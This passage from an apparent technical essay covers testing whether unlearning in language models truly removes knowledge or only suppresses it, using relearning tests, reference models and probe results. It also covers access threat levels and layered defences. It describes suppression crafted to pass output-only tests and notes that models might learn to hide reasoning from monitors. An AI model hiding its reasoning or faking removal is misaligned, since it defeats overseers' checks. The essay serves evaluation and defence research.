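In the worked example, the structural queries already refute the claim of removal. A model that matches the reference on every query still needs a relearning test, because its weights may contain knowledge that none of the queries brought out.

Kaleem demonstrated this with models that were certain to contain the facts. He froze their lower layers before unlearning, so whatever those layers encoded had to remain. On direct questions and paraphrases, he could barely distinguish these models from models that had never been taught the facts. But when he trained both kinds on half of the forgotten people, accuracy on the other half rose more in the unlearned models than in the never-taught ones.

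He then tested models unlearned with NPO and RMU. Linear probes found about as little trace of the facts in these models as in a model that was never taught them, but the unlearned models still relearned the facts faster. A clean probe result is therefore not enough to show removal.

Yang and Yeung tried to defeat their own output tests by lowering the scores of the correct answers by a fixed amount in a model that knew the facts. In 12 of 45 cases, the model passed every output-only test. They note that relearning would have detected the suppression, because the model still had all the knowledge.

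To test whether a set of facts has been removed, a developer can retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others. Deeb and Roger designed this test, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses it. The developer then needs a fair comparison for the result. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) found that models relearned facts they had once known faster than they learned comparable new ones. But the models had also practised answering those particular questions, which could explain some of the difference. The choice of retraining texts may also affect the result. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that similarity in topic between these texts and the test was not the main cause of recovery, and suggests that similar sentence structure may matter more. All the models being compared should therefore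 get the same retraining texts and the same number of training steps.

Refusal training calls for one more control, because practice that rewards answers can also teach the model to stop refusing. A developer can take a copy of a model that never had the knowledge, train it to refuse in the same way, and then give it the same practice as the model being tested. Both models have to overcome a refusal, so equal improvement supports removal, at least against that amount of retraining.

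### When no reference model exists

When retraining is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues suggest several substitutes and ask developers to state what each one fails to capture. If the model learned the material during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat only that stage, leaving the material out. The developer can also use a checkpoint from before the model encountered the material, or train a smaller model with and without it.

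Yang and Yeung replaced the reference with invented facts that the model had never seen. They measured how much each fact's probability had changed since before the model learned the forget set, and rejected the claim of forgetting if the supposedly forgotten facts had gained significantly more probability than the invented ones. The test rejected all 45 models that still had the knowledge and accepted 44 of 45 true references. Passing the test does not prove removal, because only 28% of the unlearned models that passed were statistically equivalent to never having learned the facts.

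The test can reject chance only if it uses enough facts. Four forgotten and four never-seen facts can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so even the strongest possible result has a 1 in 70 probability under chance. After correction for 20 candidate models, the test required 1 in 400. Using sixteen never-seen facts instead of four raised the number of possible divisions to 4,845, which made that threshold reachable.

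The approach also fails when a model can infer the forgotten facts from what it keeps. On TOFU, even the true reference predicted the forgotten answers much better than invented ones, so the test rejected every unlearned model, however good. Yang and Yeung's procedure labels such cases "uncertified". The prisoner's dilemma would probably be one, since a model can work out much of its logic from general knowledge. A developer could instead invent a game with an unfamiliar rule, teach it to one copy of a model and not to another, and test whether refusal training removes it. That would test the method, but it wouldn't show whether the original model had lost the prisoner's dilemma.

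Without any substitute, a developer can still compare the refusal-trained model with the original. If the refusal-trained model scored 78% and the original 80%, the developer would know that the training had barely reduced performance on structural queries, but not how much of that performance came from the forget set.

### Who has to be stopped

Whether suppression is enough depends on what people can do with the model.

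| Who has access | What they can do | What suppression offers |
|---|---|---|
| User of a monitored service | Send prompts | It stops ordinary direct questions, and the provider can add filters, watch for repeated attempts and fix failures |
| Customer who may fine-tune | Send prompts and train the model on chosen data | Training may weaken the refusal, but the provider can still screen the data, retest the model and filter its answers |
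| Anyone holding the weights | Inspect, change and retrain the model unobserved | Only the effort of undoing it |

Suppression may be enough for a monitored service. Yoon and colleagues accept that it is often sufficient when the goal is only to control outputs. Bogen and colleagues cite a legal precedent from 2019, when the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google had to remove certain links from its search results in EU countries. The ruling did not necessarily require deletion of the underlying data, but the measures had to prevent people from reaching the links by searching for the person's name, or at least seriously discourage them. A model that reliably refuses requests containing a person's name restricts access in a similar way. Refusal is much less effective if the provider is worried about a skill, because a user can ask for help with a structural problem without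 triggering the refusal.

A customer who can fine-tune the model is harder to stop. Even harmless training data can weaken a refusal, so the provider should repeat the tests after each customer's fine-tuning. But the provider still runs the model and can block an answer that the model fails to refuse.

Once the weights are public, nobody can impose such controls. Siddiqui and colleagues think the strongest defence for open models is to control the training data. Before publishing a refusal-trained model, a developer should assume that others will eventually gain access to any capability that remains in its weights.

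### One layer of defence, but not deletion

Siddiqui and colleagues argue for suppression as part of a wider defence. They describe three layers of control: the training data, the model's weights and activations, and the system around the model. Refusal training acts on the weights, but they classify it as suppression. They recommend combining the layers because each has its own weaknesses. They also argue that making a capability harder to reach is valuable even if, as some people think, knowledge in large models is too interconnected to remove, because most attackers have limited time and resources.

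An extra layer helps less if it misses the same requests as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that a trained refusal and an output filter each miss 10% of unwanted requests. If their failures are independent, only 1% of unwanted requests get past both. If both rely on the target's name, requests that avoid the name may get past both, and the combined miss rate could stay close to 10%.

Suppression is still different from deletion. Bogen and colleagues warn that if a law requires a company to remove particular training data, suppressing the outputs would probably not satisfy it. Suppression can even require a company to keep the information, because a filter that blocks Spider-Man, for example, has to recognise him. The difference also affects safety decisions. A company that believes a capability is gone might publish the weights, relax its monitoring or allow fine-tuning, all of which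 are riskier if the capability is only hidden. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) treats output tests as useful for measuring what a model reveals to users, but not as sufficient evidence that the forget set's influence is gone. An accurate description of the model in the worked example would be that it answers 2% of direct questions about the dilemma and keeps about 96% of its learned advantage on structural ones.

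Removal does not guarantee suppression either, so a developer who needs both has to test for both. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still produce pictures that resemble Mickey Mouse, partly because its training data includes photographs that people took of him.

### Deriving removed knowledge again

Removal may also achieve little if a capable model can reconstruct the removed knowledge. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that knows that a tiger is a big, striped cat and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer can remove the concept of a tiger, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras and "cat" for other animals. A user can then restore the concept by describing a tiger in the prompt. Even a model that had never encountered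 tigers would have this weakness, so Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers.

The objection is stronger for skills, which a model can often work out from scratch, than for arbitrary facts. The never-trained model's score shows how much a model can derive. In the worked example it solves 35% of the structural queries, so removal could lower the original's score by 45 points, from 80% to 35%. If a more capable never-trained model solved 75%, removal could lower the original's score by only 5 points.

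Removing knowledge can still help when a model is able to derive it again. The model may need a longer and more explicit chain of reasoning, which takes more time, creates more chances for error and gives a monitor more to detect. A developer can measure this by testing the models with both short and long limits on their reasoning. If the never-trained model catches up only under the long limit, removal has at least made the capability slower to use and easier to notice.

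This advantage depends on someone reading the reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues consider such monitoring fragile, although they cite arguments that reasoning traces are more faithful when a model needs them to solve a hard problem. Training the model to avoid being stopped might teach it to hide its reasoning, but stopping a suspicious trace does not do so by itself. Someone who runs the weights privately can let the model reason for as long as it needs, with no monitor.
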